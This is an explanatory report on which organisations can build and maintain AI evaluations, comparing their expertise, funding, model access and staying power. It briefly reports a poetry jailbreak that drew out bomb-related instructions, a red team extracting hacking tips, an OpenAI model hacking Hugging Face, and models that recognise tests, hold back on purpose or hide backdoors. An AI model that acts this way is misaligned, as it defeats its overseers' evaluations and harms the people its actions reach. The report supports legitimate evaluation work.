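# Which organisations can build which AI evaluations

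## What does building an AI evaluation involve, and who builds them?

An AI evaluation is an empirical test of an AI system. It may measure what the system can do, how it tends to behave, how well its safeguards hold, or what effect it has on people. Testers usually give the system questions or situations and analyse its responses. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model and what to stop it from doing. Governments use them to learn about dangers such as AI help with hacking or weapons, and businesses use them when choosing what to buy.

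In September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that there are only a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Making the tests they use can require subject experts, access to unreleased models, a good deal of money, and sometimes a laboratory or state secrets. Few organisations have all of these, so it matters which organisations can build which tests.

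### Building, running and judging

Building an evaluation means designing and making the test. Running it means putting a particular model through it, and judging means deciding what the scores imply, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. Different organisations can do these jobs. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the San Francisco company Edison Scientific, released more than 1,900 biology research tasks in *LABBench2*, along with software for running them. Contributors to Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of open tests, then ran parts of it on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model scored 79.9% on questions about the scientific literature, compared with 81.5% in the builders' results (Inspect Evals, *LABBench2* results page, 2026). Official guidance sometimes treats the jobs separately too. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced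 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, covers how to run existing tests but not how to build them or interpret the results.

The separation works well for a model-neutral test, which people can build without access to the model it will later measure. It breaks down for elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, extra training or extra computing that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. For example, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two ways on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the minimal software ARC Prize uses for every model, where Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The best score was 99.9% with software that used the memory features OpenAI had designed for the model. Whoever chooses that software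 is in effect building part of the test, and can hardly do it well without access to the model. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue more generally in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that hand-tuned elicitation takes repeated trials on each model, so the builder may need about as much access as the person running the test.

Judging a score also depends on knowing how the builder set up the evaluation. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch put its 99.9% beside 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had earned its score with the minimal software. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that the like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, and acknowledged that the outlet had made the same mistake.

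An organisation can write tasks for an evaluation without controlling how they are scored. In a 2025 exercise among government testing institutes, Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published records credit the lead institutes with running those tasks, and that the scoring followed the lead institutes' framework. Adan and colleagues therefore distinguish authority over content (contributing tasks, data or languages) from authority over the framework, which includes what counts as harm and how to score it.

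### From a risk to a finished test

Several groups have built tests of whether a model can work out why a routine laboratory procedure went wrong, and these tests are a harmless example of the steps in building an evaluation.

The work starts with a description of the risk, covering who might come to harm, by what route, and what the AI system would contribute. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls this risk modelling and warns that it often takes highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might follow them. The laboratory test needs much less of this information. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on the work of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, Cai (2025) described the concern as AI making rare expertise commonplace, which helps science but also people with bad intentions.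 A few biologists can describe that risk without a security clearance.

Next the builder narrows the concern to something a test can measure. "Is the model good at biology?" is too broad to score, but a test can score whether the model can name the one mistake in a written procedure, given a description of the failed result. SecureBio aims for one ability per evaluation and then combines evaluations into suites. This step mostly takes thought from people who understand both biology and testing, yet builders often leave it half done. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

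Writing the tasks takes most of the expert time. For ProtocolQA2, a set of 125 tasks inside LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues hired domain experts and gave them published protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for experiments. The experts could also submit their own. Each expert introduced an error that would unambiguously spoil the result, such as a changed incubation temperature, then described the bad outcome and asked for the cause. OpenAI built a similar test, TroubleshootingBench, described in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Its scientists, all with PhDs, wrote out 52 procedures they had personally used and wrote three questions on each. A model is less likely to have seen that material in training.

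The software company Benchling used another source, the changes scientists make when they adapt published protocols on its platform. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) turned those changes into 149 tasks. An outsider without such records could not have copied the method.

The cost of this kind of work varies widely. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI assistants that serve groups, budgets $16,800 for 880 hours of human labour at $15 to $20 an hour, plus about $36,500 for computing, some of it to test the first models. PhD biologists would presumably cost more. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that OpenAI spent at least $500,000 writing and validating GDPval, a test based on work from 44 occupations, while a comparable set of AI-generated tasks cost under $1,000. The paper reports low-to-medium confidence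 in the $500,000 figure, a rough calculation from standard wages, and acknowledges that GDPval's data may still be better.

The builder then chooses the elicitation method, which requires computing, engineers' time and access to models. Tuning prompts on the tasks used for the final score would inflate that score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore suggests, as a starting point, tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks and keeping the other 20 to 30% unseen until the end. On a test the size of ProtocolQA2, that would leave between 25 and 38 tasks for the final score, which isn't many for telling two good models apart.

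A scoring rule comes next. Laurent and colleagues instruct the model to name a single important error, because models tend to list several possible fixes, and a long enough list would often include the right one. Sivakumar and colleagues score free-text answers against a list of criteria. Each criterion *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ, and the answer earns *s*ᵢ points on it, from 0 to 2:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ 2*w*ᵢ

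An answer that fully meets a criterion of weight 3 and misses one of weight 1 scores 6 out of 8, or 75%. The best of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5, averaged 59.2%. One of the nine models also graded the answers. Grading with an AI model is cheap but needs checking against human graders.

A percentage score means little unless you know how people do on the same tasks. OpenAI gave TroubleshootingBench to 12 outside experts with PhDs and used the 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its reference point. A model scoring only 37% would have beaten most of the experts, though with 12 people that reference point depends on how two or three of them did. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on its games and paid them $115 per 90-minute session. Sivakumar and colleagues had no human baseline and relied on expert reviewers' judgement that the questions were answerable. Only 32.4% of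 the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with people.

Then the builder has to check validity, meaning whether the score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. Sivakumar and colleagues argue that the problems experts invent for laboratory tests may differ from those that come up in real work, and they concede that their own test doesn't show whether a model improves results at the bench. Finding that out requires work in a laboratory, where SecureBio has tried some AI-generated protocols. Cheaper checks include independent review (at least two PhD scientists read every Benchling task) and keeping questions private, so that models can't learn the answers in training. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* described a testing programme in which the US standards agency NIST keeps questions private by using blind data. But outsiders can't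 easily inspect or repeat a test they can't see.

The last part of the work is documentation, which takes staff time and some willingness to be checked. The AI Security Institute writes down its methods, baselines and the expected form of its results before it receives a model, partly because it has so little time afterwards. Documentation elsewhere is less thorough. The Next Web reported that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked up an internal test of false statements in OpenAI's technical report on Astra and found that the report did not even give the number of test items.

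### The main forms of evaluation

All three laboratory tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that can be used to compare models. Once built, they are quick to use. The AI Security Institute says its automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. It warns against drawing strong conclusions from these tests alone because they don't mirror real use.

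In an agentic evaluation, the model uses tools over many steps. SecureBio's ABC-Bench, for example, has models write scripts and protocols for biology tasks. The builder usually has to supply both the tasks and a working computer environment isolated from other systems. A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with a model's help and without it, for instance with only an internet search. Studying a laboratory skill this way could require recruits, lab benches and supervisors. The AI Security Institute allows several weeks for its most intensive testing, which can include such studies.

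Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a system on purpose to find its failures. The Institute's experts either work through a set scenario or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. They learn a lot about a few cases, usually trying each scenario only once. Tests of a model's tendencies measure how likely it is to behave in some way, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned to it. Builders of these tests also face the problem that a model may recognise the test and behave differently. Studies of social effects examine what AI does to individuals and groups, such as whether it shifts people's beliefs. NIST, a public body, has piloted a study of AI's risks and impacts, in which five organisations submitted seven applications for testing.

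### Who builds them

- Public bodies include AI safety institutes, the government offices that test advanced AI. The UK has the AI Security Institute. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests general abilities and coordinates national-security tests in hacking, chemistry and biology, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).
- Academics build tests as part of their research, usually in order to publish them.
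- Independent researchers work alone or in small groups without an institution behind them. One person can get quite far: BioLP-bench, another test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, has a single author.
- Evaluation nonprofits specialise in testing and live largely on grants and donations. SecureBio and METR, which tests how capable and autonomous models are, belong here.
- Commercial evaluators are firms that build or run tests as a business or alongside one. Benchling is an example of the second sort.
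- AI companies test their own models, often with tests they have built themselves, as OpenAI did with TroubleshootingBench and GDPval.

Outside the AI companies and the government, people often call all of these third-party evaluators.

### Able and suitable

Thurnherr and colleagues base a sorting procedure on the distinction between who can build a given test and which of those capable builders should. To be capable, a builder needs skills, information, money and sufficient access to the model. Its suitability depends on how fast it would work, how independent it is, and whether a public body would notice if the test were poor.

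Ability rules out few organisations for the laboratory test. *K-Bench* (2026) lists five more tests of experimental procedure, none of them among the three described above. The harder question is whose test to trust. OpenAI had the scientists and the money to build TroubleshootingBench, but it also chose the expert score against which it would measure its own models. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) makes the standard objection that companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, however sophisticated their methods, just as they cannot credibly audit their own accounts. That seems right, but the objection is weaker when outsiders can inspect and rerun the test, as they can with LABBench2. Giving the job to a regulator would not necessarily solve the problem, because regulators can order an evaluation but, as the same paper notes, rarely have the expertise to design one.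 Ability is the main constraint for a test built on classified weapons data, because most of the organisations listed above could not lawfully see the material.

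## What can each kind of organisation bring to the work?

Permission to see state secrets is one of several resources for building an evaluation. The builder also needs people who know the subject, money to pay them, computing power, models to try the test on, and someone to maintain the test after its first release. Governments, universities, nonprofits and companies have very different amounts of these resources, and even two governments with similar aims can differ widely.

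### Public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the largest government testers. Its *About* page lists £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October.

The money lets the Institute study many subjects. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving says the Institute's main worries about catastrophe are biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Other teams study persuasion, emotional reliance on chatbots and attacks on critical infrastructure. Most evaluators outside government cover one or two of these subjects.

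In one of its hacking tests, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the attack would usually take a skilled person 20 hours, and that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. Building such a test takes people who know how real break-ins unfold and engineers who can make a network for the model to attack. The Institute can also work quickly. It released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, probably because most of the tests already existed. Its red team, which has a custom program that sends a chatbot thousands of automated prompts, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

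Hiring is harder for the Institute, which pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 (about $195,000). Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the Institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that rigid promotion rules also frustrate people, and that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can miss someone with a rare technical skill. The Institute has tried a faster approval route for specialist hires, which Wallich thinks has helped.

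The AI Security Institute works with Britain's security agencies, and its interim director used to be the chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but some require vetting, which usually depends on at least two years' recent residence in the UK, or ten or more for the highest level. So an expert who moves from San Francisco to London could spend years writing hacking tasks without permission to see the most secret material.

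CAISI, the American counterpart, has far less money and far fewer staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a smaller gap, with the British institute at almost six times CAISI's funding, because it also counts a government technology loan that brings CAISI to about $15 million this year. It adds that the British institute has more than three times the staff, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people.

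CAISI's $10 million budget has not changed for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. A bill before the House would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. The think tank IFP estimated that all the tasks the administration's AI Action Plan gives the centre would cost $84 million a year, and that a minimal version with little beyond basic evaluations would cost $26 million.

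More money would not fix all of CAISI's problems. The White House removed one CAISI director after four days in April 2026, and his successor resigned within months. The centre, which the administration has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still has no permanent leader. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, so outside researchers can no longer check or borrow from that work. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with three recent models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, though CAISI may have reported some privately. Transformer also says many people rate CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington.

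IFP expects CAISI to work with departments such as Energy and Homeland Security, which have their own specialists, to build tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A private evaluator would struggle to bring together the same expertise.

The European Union's AI Office is larger than CAISI, but building tests is a small part of its work. The Commission said in a 2026 parliamentary reply that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026) advertises about 40 more posts for 2027, if the budget allows. These start as one-year contracts and can be extended to six years in total.

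The technology specialists among those recruits may develop benchmarks and run evaluations, but also investigate companies that break the law. A busy year of enforcement could leave them little time for new tests. The Office already pays outside specialists for some of the technical work, including SecureBio on biology and METR on loss of control.

Public funding usually lasts longer than a research grant, though a change of government can disrupt it. In 2026 the new British government disbanded the department that housed the AI Security Institute. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, asked for assurance that the Institute would keep its momentum. He expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, or three generations of leading models.

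### Universities and independent researchers

Universities have experts in almost every field an evaluation might cover, including fields AI companies seldom hire from, such as linguistics or social work. They also have laboratories, students who can write and check tasks, and ethics boards that can approve studies on human volunteers. Academics generally publish their methods, so others can repeat the test and find its mistakes.

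Some good academic tests need little equipment. The New York Times mentions researchers in Italy who used poetry to get an AI model to give bomb-related instructions. Anyone with access to the model could have tried this, and the researchers' useful contribution was the idea.

Computing is a bigger problem for academics than labour. It took up more than two-thirds of the budget for *One Assistant, Many Memories*. Agentic evaluations make the problem worse because a model may work on one task for hours, and the builder has to repeat the run several times to get a reliable score. A university group can ask an AI company for free credits or apply for a government grant, but it then has to wait for the company or the government to decide.

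Academic tests also tend to lose the people who built them. A grant ends after a few years, and the student who understood the code graduates. Journals and hiring committees reward a new benchmark much more than corrections to an old one. This matters little for a test that only has to demonstrate something once, like the poetry attack, but a lot for one that a regulator wants to use every time a company releases a model.

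Independent researchers have even less money, but they can start work on an idea the same day they have it. They can build their own tests, like BioLP-bench, or add to open collections such as Inspect Evals. Institutions have made this easier by releasing free software, so a volunteer can now write the tasks and reuse most of the software needed to run them. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, its toolkit for running evaluations, and in June 2026 it began releasing other parts of the engineering behind its own tests.

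Bounties let an organisation pay outsiders without hiring them. In November 2024 the AI Security Institute offered one for new evaluations and for agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. A bounty suits work that an outsider can do alone and a reviewer can check quickly. It brings in people who would never apply for a government job, or who couldn't get one. The sponsor still has to read all the entries, and some will be poor.

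Hackathons, where people build prototypes over a day or a weekend, are better for finding ideas than for finishing tests, because expert review and a human baseline take much longer. Hackathons also cost the host money, and IFP lists them among the things that CAISI would have to do without on a budget of $26 million a year.

Individuals rarely see a model before its release and have no lawful way to get classified material. Most could not run a human baseline as large as ARC Prize's. Individuals also have no legal department to ask about publishing a dangerous finding.

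### Evaluation nonprofits

Nonprofits tend to know one or two risks very well. METR, for example, studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents. For most of its history it has measured what agents can do on a computer, with tasks that range from small code edits to AI research without human help. More recently it has studied whether agents take actions that nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice. Its staff investigated the 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model hacked the AI tools company Hugging Face.

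METR lists 25 technical staff, besides its leadership, policy and operations teams. Its 2024 tax filing, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows revenue of $13.6 million, almost all of it donations, and spending of $8.2 million, about half of it on pay. METR ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months of spending at that rate.

The work costs more than the filing shows, because AI companies give METR large amounts of free model use that it would otherwise have to buy, though it accepts no money from them. A nonprofit without those arrangements would need a bigger budget to run the same tests.

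METR's highest-paid listed employee earned about $244,000 in 2024, which is more than the British institute pays most of its staff but much less than pay packages at AI companies. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that hiring is the main limit on METR's research, and that fundraising limits hiring because AI companies keep raising pay. More donations would therefore help, but only if the right people are willing to work for a nonprofit salary.

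SecureBio evaluates AI models' biology capabilities, roughly as METR evaluates their autonomy. It tripled its AI team in 2025, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). Its best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, which lets testers compare models with human experts. SecureBio keeps several other biology benchmarks private. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in the safety documents for major models. That reach is unusual for a small organisation, and it comes from combining virologists and software engineers in one team, which few universities or companies do. Mueller and Donoughe say that nobody yet knows how scores on these benchmarks translate into real-world danger.

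Epoch AI studies trends in AI and builds tests, the best known of which is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to its *Funders* page. That is nearly half of what Coefficient Giving has granted it since 2022. Coefficient Giving also provided more than nine-tenths of the money from the larger donations for which Epoch gives an amount. The same funder supports SecureBio with a multi-year grant, so several evaluators could lose funding at once if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities.

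Other groups are just as specialised. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by AI models, and Transluce makes tools for examining how models behave. The people in this field often know each other. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies and safety officials defend these close ties, saying that the research community has always been small and that former company staff are well placed to test models. They are right about the skill, but in such a small field a new evaluator often grows by hiring from an existing one, which adds less to the total capacity for evaluation than the number of organisations suggests.

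### Commercial evaluators

Companies sell evaluations to AI developers, to governments and to businesses that want to use AI. Irregular specialises in hacking, Gray Swan in attacks on models' safeguards, and Scale AI in data work and benchmarks. Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Firms in other industries, such as Benchling, can also build good evaluations if they own the right records.

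Contractors have the advantage of a customer who pays for the work and can keep paying, so they can hire at market rates without waiting for a grant committee. Those that already work for the military may also have staff with security clearances, which would be useful for weapons or hacking tests.

Customers also decide what firms build. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many existing evaluations look only at performance and leave out how often a model introduces security flaws into software, or how much its answers vary between attempts. Booz Allen sells evaluations and gains if people think the existing ones are inadequate, but a buyer of AI software would clearly want to know both things. Other tests have no obvious corporate buyer, such as RealityTest, which the AI Security Institute released in June 2026 to check in five languages whether AI systems admit to being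 AI when people ask.

### AI companies

AI companies have more money, computing power and engineers than any other kind of evaluation builder, and they have access to their models before anyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory, about three times what the AI Security Institute receives in a year, though the credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value.

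An AI company's engineers know best how its models work, which helps with elicitation. Its staff can test unfinished versions during training, when changes are easiest to make, while an outsider may get a few days with the model before release. The company can also retrain a model to see what it could do without its safeguards.

AI companies can bring usage logs, which record what people ask a model to do. The logs can show which kinds of misuse are common and how people word their requests. Evaluation builders who have them can make a test resemble real use, and later check whether its scores predicted what happened in practice. Privacy and commercial secrecy keep most of these logs inside the companies.

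OpenAI's GDPval shows that a company can pay for a broad set of tasks that few other builders could afford. IFP assigned few staff to general ability tests in both of its plans for CAISI because it thinks industry already does them well. It would still have CAISI run and review such tests, partly as an independent check.

Companies mostly lack secret information about weapons. They also know their own models best, so their results are hard to compare with a rival's. The New York Times reports that outside researchers regularly find dangerous gaps that the companies' own safety teams left. That may be because outsiders try different things, not because they are more skilled.

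Companies also pay outside organisations to build tests. OpenAI hired Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, and Anthropic paid Epoch AI for a small benchmark pilot. SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several AI companies. These arrangements combine company money with outside expertise, but they carry some risk of bias.

### What evaluations cost to build and run

Few builders publish their costs. The available figures measure different things: some are budgets, some are grants, and some are estimates by outsiders.

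| What the money pays for | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for AI assistants that serve groups | About $53,000 | Budget for labour and computing in *One Assistant, Many Memories* |
| Human baseline for ARC Prize's games | Roughly $57,500 or more | About 500 people at $115 a session |
| Improvements to FrontierMath | $70,000 | Grant to Epoch AI |
| Pilot for a new benchmark | $200,000 | Grant to Epoch AI |
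| GDPval's tasks | At least $500,000 | Outside estimate, with low-to-medium confidence |
| One year of monitoring AI and running evaluations at a fully funded CAISI | $13.7 million | Estimate by IFP |
| One year of developing evaluations and standards at a fully funded CAISI | $24.6 million | Estimate by IFP |

A university group can afford a modest benchmark, but a permanent programme that covers several risks costs hundreds of times more, mostly because of staff. IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, so its $24.6 million would pay for about 70 people. Its allowance for computing equals only 8% of its staff and overhead costs. That may be too little for long agentic tests. Epoch AI alone received $600,000 for computing in July 2026, though not only for evaluations.

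IFP based its figures on interviews with evaluators and comparisons with similar bodies, and nobody has yet run a CAISI of that size. The figures also cover technical standards, so the evaluations alone would cost less.

Running a test takes labour too. After elicitation, staff read the model's work, which IFP says can fill hundreds of pages, to see whether the model solved the problem properly, guessed or failed because the question was faulty. Staff have to repeat both steps for each new model.

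### Why upkeep matters as much as construction

IFP assumes that CAISI's tests could run for many years before they need major changes, so its plan puts most of the engineering at the start and moves the engineers to other work afterwards. That assumption looks too optimistic. About 14 months after its launch, the hardest tier of FrontierMath could no longer separate models because they scored so high. On ARC Prize's games, GPT-6 Astra scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol with the same software. METR's website used to list finding new security flaws as something AI would probably be able to do one day, but METR has deleted that example because AI can do it now.

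Some tests will last longer, such as those for hidden backdoors, which don't become useless just because models get better at mathematics. A saturated test can still show that a smaller or cheaper model has reached a dangerous level of capability, which matters when anyone can download the model. But it can't show how far the best models have gone past that level, which a government deciding about a new release would usually want to know.

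To keep a test useful, its builder has to write harder tasks, replace questions whose answers have leaked, fix mistakes as they are found, and update the software when models gain new features such as memory. New tasks may also need a new human baseline. Epoch AI received a $70,000 grant in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath, and OpenAI paid it for an audit of the test's data in 2026. Epoch has also started a separate collection of unsolved mathematics problems, which should take longer to saturate but is harder to score because nobody knows the answers in advance.

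Using AI to write evaluation tasks can make them cheaper to produce, so a builder can replace stale ones far more often. Experts still have to check that the new tasks are correct and measure the same thing as the old ones, and experts in virology or weapons are scarce.

Because evaluations need upkeep, an organisation's ability to maintain a test matters as well as its ability to build one. A lone researcher or PhD student may write an excellent first version but have no reason or money to write a second. Grants for a single project have the same weakness. General funding such as Epoch's is better, since the organisation can spend it on routine repairs. A yearly public budget is also better, if it keeps its political support. Mueller and Donoughe describe SecureBio's licensing to AI companies as a more durable way to keep its tests in use, and customers pay licence fees only while they find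 the test worth having. Volunteers can also hand a finished test to a shared collection, where others can repair it.

### Builders and their resources

The table is original to this report and combines the evidence in this section with some general judgement. Individual organisations differ a good deal from the typical case.

| Builder | Specialist knowledge | Money and computing | Unreleased models | State secrets | Speed | Staying power |
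|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | Broad in the UK, thinner in the US and EU | Large in the UK, small in the US | Usually by agreement | Yes, for staff with clearance | Slow to hire, fast once tests exist | Good, but exposed to politics |
| Academics | Deep, in almost any subject | Small | Rarely | Rarely | Moderate | Weak after the grant ends |
| Independent researchers | Varies widely | Very small | Rarely | Almost never | Very fast for small tests | Weak, unless others take over the test |
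| Evaluation nonprofits | Deep, in one or two risks | Moderate, often with free model use | Often, by agreement | Limited | Fast | Depends on a few funders |
| Commercial evaluators | Depends on the firm's trade | Depends on clients | When a developer is the client | Some contractors | Fast once they have a contract | Good while clients pay |
| AI companies | Strong in engineering, and able to hire other experts | Very large | Yes, their own | Limited | Fastest for their own models | Good while the test is useful to the company |

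## How does access to a model limit who can test it?

The best-known AI models run on their developers' computers, so outsiders can test them only in the ways the developers allow. Anyone can type questions into a chatbot, but some evaluations require retraining the model or reading the records of how the company made it, which very few people outside the company can do.

### Levels of access

Most academics and independent researchers have only an ordinary account, so they test the same product that customers use. That is enough for tests of everyday behaviour, such as whether a chatbot admits to being AI. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and how outsiders can start testing only after the release, when the model may already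 have done some harm.

Companies also cap how many questions an account can ask, which makes rare behaviour hard to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester who makes *n* attempts will see it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

which is only about 10% for 1,000 attempts. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000. Most university groups can't afford runs that long, and in joint tests between governments some partners may depend on another institute's computing.

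Testers need fewer attempts if they can see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each possible next word or part of a word. They can multiply the probabilities of each piece of an answer to get the chance of that exact answer, even if the model never produces it. This works best for short answers, because a model could word a long plan in many ways. Charnock and colleagues call access to log-probabilities "grey-box". It lies between black-box access, where testers see only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box access, where they have full use of its internal workings.

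Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on the tester's own examples, can bring out abilities that prompting misses. It gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could do with the model, especially if customers will also be able to fine-tune it. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Companies offer fine-tuning on some closed models, but evaluators usually need a special agreement to train on harmful material.

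A model that won't plan a cyberattack may be unable to, or may only have learned to refuse. Evaluators can find out by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse. They need this version most when they test weapons and hacking ability. AI companies usually lend it only to government institutes and a few trusted evaluators, because a dishonest evaluator could use it in a real attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have also let the British and American institutes study their classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, to look for ways around them.

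Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In tests of deception, the full text can help show whether a model failed at a task or held back on purpose, though it may leave out things that influenced the answer. Customers often see only a summary, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

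White-box access includes a model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer) and its gradients, which show how small changes to the model or its input would change the result. Researchers can use these to look for internal patterns that go with lying, or alter the activations to bring out hidden abilities. They also have a much better chance of finding a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. Developers have white-box access to their own models, and anyone can have it to open-weight models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model. That may be changing, as OpenAI has since agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, analyse OpenAI's models during training, according to ITPro's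 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Training records cover the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They help evaluators identify what dangerous knowledge a model may have learned and when an unwanted behaviour appeared. Benchmark builders could also check whether their test answers had leaked into the training data. Companies guard these records as trade secrets, and in January no leading company seemed to have shown outsiders more than a general description of its data.

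Evaluators who can talk to staff and read internal documents can judge a company's precautions as well as its models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts that included the passages it meant to keep from the public. Businesses that buy AI need to test it in their own setting but rarely have the information they need from its developer, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

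### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that evaluators need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. They can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so good answers on a test are weak evidence of how the model will respond to the rest. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards (jailbreaks). White-box access, which includes access to the model's weights, gives evaluators many more methods, and information about how a company built and tested its model lets them check the company's claims. Deeper access makes a model easier to steal, but the paper suggests that evaluators can work on the company's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers.

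*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and has some advantages over stronger access. The results reflect how the system would behave in practice, whereas a pattern in the activations needs interpreting. The same test also works on models that are built differently, and the developer reveals less about its system. But the paper leaves open when an audit needs stronger access, so it conflicts with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest.

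The case for white-box access has since become stronger, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model could behave well in an evaluation and differently after release. Asking such a model more questions might only produce more good behaviour. Apollo wants deeper access for its own work, but its argument still seems right for tests of deception. White-box access matters less for testing whether a model knows some chemistry, provided the model answers as well as it can. Most of the evidence that white-box methods work better comes from open-weight models, so it is unclear how much these methods would add for the most advanced closed models.

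### Building tests without access

Builders need no special access to make tests that work on any model, such as LABBench2's laboratory questions, ARC Prize's games or a simulated company network for a model to attack. They need a model to try the tests on, but an older or cheaper one is enough.

Open-weight models also let academics develop white-box methods, such as attacks on activations, and publish the code. An evaluator with better access to a closed model can then try the method on it. This can fail, because a method that reads activations won't run through an ordinary interface, and one that works on a weaker model may miss behaviour that only a stronger model shows.

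Tuned elicitation is even harder to prepare in advance. The software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC Prize's games relied on the model's own memory features, so nobody could have tuned it on a model without them.

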